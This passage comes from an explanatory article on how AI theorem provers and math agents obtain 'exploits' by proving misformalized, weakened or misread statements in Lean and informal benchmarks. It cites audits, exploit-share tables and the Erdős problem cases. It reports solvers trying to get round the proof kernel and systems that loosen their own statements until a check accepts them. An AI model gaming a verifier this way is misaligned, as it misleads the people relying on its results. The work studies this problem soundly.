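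Adding tests had less consistent effects in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues made some tests of combined features visible, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. The agents revise their programs in response to the visible tests, so adding tests changes the search weights as well as which programs pass. If the weights had stayed fixed, extra tests that every intended solution passes could only have lowered the exploit share. The new tests helped when the agent could build the combined features but had lacked a reason to. On the compiler task, the agent struggled to satisfy all the tests at once.

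## Machine-checked mathematics and statements that say the wrong thing

In most of the cases so far, one specification accepted both intended solutions and exploits, so a search could return either. In machine-checked mathematics, by contrast, the specification is the statement of a theorem, and usually either every proof of it gives the author what they wanted or none does.

### What a proof check establishes

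Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The claim that there is always a larger prime might look like this:

```
theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by sorry
```

The brackets introduce a natural number n. The claim that follows is that some number p is greater than n and prime. The word "sorry" stands in for the proof, which the solver must supply. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, then checks every step.

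Solvers can try to get round the kernel, so careful evaluators add further checks. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the supplied statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes the kernel again in an isolated environment. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, even if that statement differs from what its author meant.

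If the person writing the theorem above had typed "or" instead of "and", p would only have to be greater than n or prime, so n + 1 would do. No matter how it is proved, this version does not show the author that there are infinitely many primes. Any valid proof of the original statement is an intended solution, because the author wanted to know whether the claim is true. The exploit share among proofs of a single statement is therefore normally 0% or 100%, and a prover's overall share depends on which statements it proves.

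There are exceptions, because a proof can establish more than its statement requires. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of Lean statements with the same name, maintained by Google DeepMind. The collection's version of Erdős problem 124 mistakenly included an extra hypothesis, which made the theorem weaker. But the proof that Boris Alexeev obtained using the AI system Aristotle never relied on that hypothesis, so it also worked for the corrected version.

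Even the corrected version may not have been what Erdős meant. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, explained that Erdős had posed two versions and that the AI had solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it.

### Statements that leave the answer open

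Some problems require an answer as well as a proof. For a question such as "What is the smallest n with property P?", the Formal Conjectures collection leaves one gap for the number and another for a proof that it is the smallest. A solver could fill the first gap with the expression "the smallest n with property P". It would then only have to prove that some number has the property. Lean would accept the result because it can check that an answer is right but not that it is informative.

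The gap can also change the meaning of the question. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 is 0. If a statement reads "1/2 × 2 = answer" and does not specify the type of number, a solver can prove that the answer is 0 by using natural numbers, or 1 by using fractions. The collection now declares the type of the answer in advance.

With such a gap, a single statement accepts both intended solutions and exploits, and the search weights matter again. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) detects flawed statements by checking whether provers can prove two different answers to a problem that has only one right answer. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol had written Lean statements for 626 problems, and the method flagged 11 of them (1.8%). The true error rate could be much higher, because the method misses statements that accept only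 a single wrong answer and those for which the provers don't find both proofs.

*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a way to close the gap. Its benchmark either fixes the answer beforehand or requires an object that meets the intended mathematical constraints. It drops problems where this change would remove the question.

### Where the errors come from

A misformalization is a formal statement that does not mean what the informal statement was intended to mean. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed, using three levels based on what was wrong with the informal text.

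| Level | State of the informal text | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Accurate and explicit | 252 (87%) |
| Underspecified | Accurate but missing details | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Not what its author intended | 16 (5%) |

One translation error involved polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The Lean definition required an odd coefficient at every position, including those above the polynomial's degree, where the coefficient is 0 and therefore even, so no polynomial could satisfy it. A statement about all such polynomials would be trivially true because there are none, while a statement that one exists would be false and therefore unprovable.

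Underspecified texts leave out conditions that experts take for granted. One problem on the mathematician Ben Green's list concerns sets of numbers between 1 and N. Its source omitted the condition that N be sufficiently large, so the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards.

Erdős problem 728 had an error in the source itself, so even an accurate formal translation would have preserved it. In simplified form, the problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a and b are both greater than εn, and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. For any ε below 1, a = b = n is a solution once n is large enough, because both sides of the divisibility condition equal n! × n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is eventually more than C log n. The source had left out an upper limit on a + b, equal to n plus a constant multiple of log n, which rules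 out this solution for large n.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate, higher count of 511 misformalization fixes merged into the collection by 2 October 2026. This figure counts fixes rather than flawed statements, and some statements, such as the one for Erdős problem 128, needed several fixes.

Proof search exposed some of these errors. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the collection's statements, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalizations. We would expect this when most of the correctly stated conjectures are too hard for the prover and some of the flawed versions are easy.

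### Errors that make a statement harder

Only some misformalizations can produce exploits. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest textbook results and supporting statements. At least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these had shifted in meaning but were still at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and only three were weaker than intended.

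The example about primes shows why the direction of the error matters. Suppose the author had mistakenly required p to lie between n and 2n. For n ≥ 1, this is a true theorem that is harder than the intended one and implies it, so a proof would still give the author the result. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and there is no prime between 0 and 0. The statement is therefore false as written and has no proof, so its satisfying set is empty and even a stronger search can't find an exploit.

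A wrongly formalized statement can be harder to prove than the intended one without implying it. Proving such a statement doesn't answer the author's question, even though the error didn't make the prover's task easier.

Unprovable statements make provers seem less capable than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 benchmark problems with mechanically proven faults and ran two provers on them. Neither prover solved any of the flawed versions, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two.

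This protection disappears if the evaluator also accepts disproofs. A prover that refutes a statement because it fails at n = 0 may appear to have refuted the conjecture. FrontierMath Erdős accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, as an evaluation of open questions must, so errors in both directions can be exploited there. If disproofs had counted in the audit of 100, the four unprovable statements could have been exploitable as well as the three weakened ones.

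### Open problems solved under the wrong reading

The largest count of misread problems comes from a study that did not use Lean. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia read informal statements and wrote informal proofs, which its built-in verifier checked in ordinary language.

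The verifier passed 212 answers. Human mathematicians could not definitively grade 12 of them, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended, and the other 50 (79%) did not. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 wrong answers but left these 50.

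Most of the misreadings came from differences in convention. Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the website's definitions, so it often took a technical term in a different but legitimate sense. Other misreadings came from omissions or copying errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Many but not all of the resulting problems were trivial.

Aletheia correctly solved the non-trivial question that the website listed as problem 75. The website had copied the question accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper but stated it correctly in two others. Feng and colleagues discovered the error only after consulting outside experts.

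The 79% figure does not apply directly to Lean. An ambiguous informal problem resembles a statement with an open answer, because the solver can choose the reading and may well reach the easier one first. In Lean, the reading is fixed before the search begins. The share was also high because Aletheia could answer so few of the intended questions. Eight of its 13 meaningful solutions were already in the literature.

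In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and variants. The agent combines a language model with feedback from Lean and a specialised prover. It solved nine of the statements, and experts checked that those nine were faithful to the original problems. Two of them, from problems 125 and 741, were first solved under a different reading of the word "density".

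The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. For some sets this limit does not exist, but the lower and upper densities always do. They are the smallest and largest values that the fraction keeps approaching as N grows.

Problem 125 is whether the set of sums a + b has positive density, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. If "density" means natural density, the answer is no as long as the fraction of integers up to N that belong to the set has no limit as N grows. If it means lower density, a prover who wants to answer no must show that this fraction keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. The agent first found a proof for natural density. After the problem's wording changed to lower density, it solved that version too.

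The first part of problem 741 concerns a set A where the sums of two members have positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts that each have this property. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the agent disproved the claim for natural density and proved it for upper density, so the answer depends on which density is meant. The version with lower density was still open when they wrote.

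The agent also helped with problem 57 on Green's list, which asks whether two particular spaces of functions are the same. It first solved a variant with real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately solve the intended version. Numerical work then suggested a counterexample, the researchers stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it worked.

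In all three cases the agent went on to solve a corrected version. These exploits were therefore less damaging than those in Long and Rinard's experiment, where the tool could not have found a correct patch for most of the blocked bugs in the time allowed. But these cases are selected successes, so they don't show how often an agent can solve the corrected problem.

### A limited stock of flawed statements

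If the exploits come from a fixed set of flawed statements, a prover that keeps improving will eventually have no new ones to find. Suppose a collection of 1,000 statements has 30 weakened ones, the same 3% as in the audit, and 970 faithful ones. The weakened ones are easy, and the prover already solves 27 of them. The table shows what happens as it improves on the rest.

| Faithful statements solved | Intended proofs | Exploits | Exploit share |
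|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 27 | 74% |
| 10% | 97 | 27 | 22% |
| 50% | 485 | 27 | 5% |

The number of exploits stays at 27 while their share falls from 74% to 5%. A prover that solved everything would produce 30 exploits, a share of 3%. Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty had the opposite effect in code generation, where the hard tasks were most prone to exploits. If the maintainers correct each flawed statement once a prover exposes it, later runs on the same collection can produce at most three more exploits.

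Open problems are near the top of the table. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of the statements it attempted, and at that rate a few misstated problems that are easy to solve can outnumber the discoveries.

The share falls only if the prover solves nearly all the flawed statements while many faithful ones remain unsolved. This did not happen on miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems that Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. They found that 85 of its 244 test statements were simpler than the problems they were supposed to express. They then ran five provers, all considerably weaker than today's best systems.

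| Prover | Simplified statements solved (of 85) | Others solved (of 159) | Simplified share of all solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50 | 72 | 41% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 63 | 79 | 44% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 64 | 95 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73 | 106 | 41% |
| Goedel-V2 | 79 | 121 | 40% |

The strongest prover solved 29 more simplified statements than the weakest, but the share of solved statements that were simplified hardly changed. Most of the simplified statements were still real competition problems, only somewhat easier, so the provers improved on them at about the same rate as on the others. Even a perfect prover would have a share of about 37%, because simplified statements make up that much of the collection.

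Repairing the problems had a much larger effect than changing the prover. In another experiment, Ospanov and colleagues had a language model translate the informal problems into Lean before the same five provers attempted them. With the unrepaired problem texts, between 37% and 43% of the accepted proofs established something much simpler than the competition problem. After they restored the competition wording, between 5% and 7% of the accepted proofs did.

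### New statements written by machines

The number of weakened statements stays limited only while nobody adds new statements. Suppose a second batch of 1,000 arrives, again with 30 weakened statements, and the prover solves 27 of those and 10% of the faithful ones. The total number of exploits doubles to 54, and their share of all proofs found stays at 22%. If a language model writes the second batch and weakens 15% of the statements, a prover with the same success rates finds 135 exploits and 85 intended proofs in that batch, so 61% of the batch's proofs are exploits.

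Language models write flawed statements, and automated checks can miss them. Ospanov and colleagues tested the translation model Herald, whose output an automated judge had rated about 97% correct. Lean experts who examined the same kind of output judged 63% to 70% of it correct. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that agents translating a textbook often made statements too loose, so that they admitted objects the textbook would have excluded and later lemmas became trivial to prove.

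The risk is greater when one system writes both the statement and the proof, because the specification is then part of what the search proposes. *AIProver* (2026) reports results for such a system on 509 hard problems. The system produced a faithful statement with a complete proof for 205 of them and a complete proof of an unfaithful statement for another 173, so 46% of its complete proofs were exploits. The same informal problem can lead to either kind of solution, and a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something may succeed by making the statement easier.

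Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model formalize 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. Before their agent could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the Lean definition produced the first few terms of the sequence correctly. This check catches many wrong definitions, but not mistakes in the formal statement of the conjecture. The agent proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproved. An exploit share can't be calculated from that number because it leaves out proofs that failed the review.

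People make these mistakes too, and machines can help find them. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 recent research papers, and then reviewed every one. Language models told to look for misformalizations still found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers fixed all the known problems before releasing the collection. By 2 October 2026, provers had proved 40 of the 50 statements, and nobody had found another misformalization.
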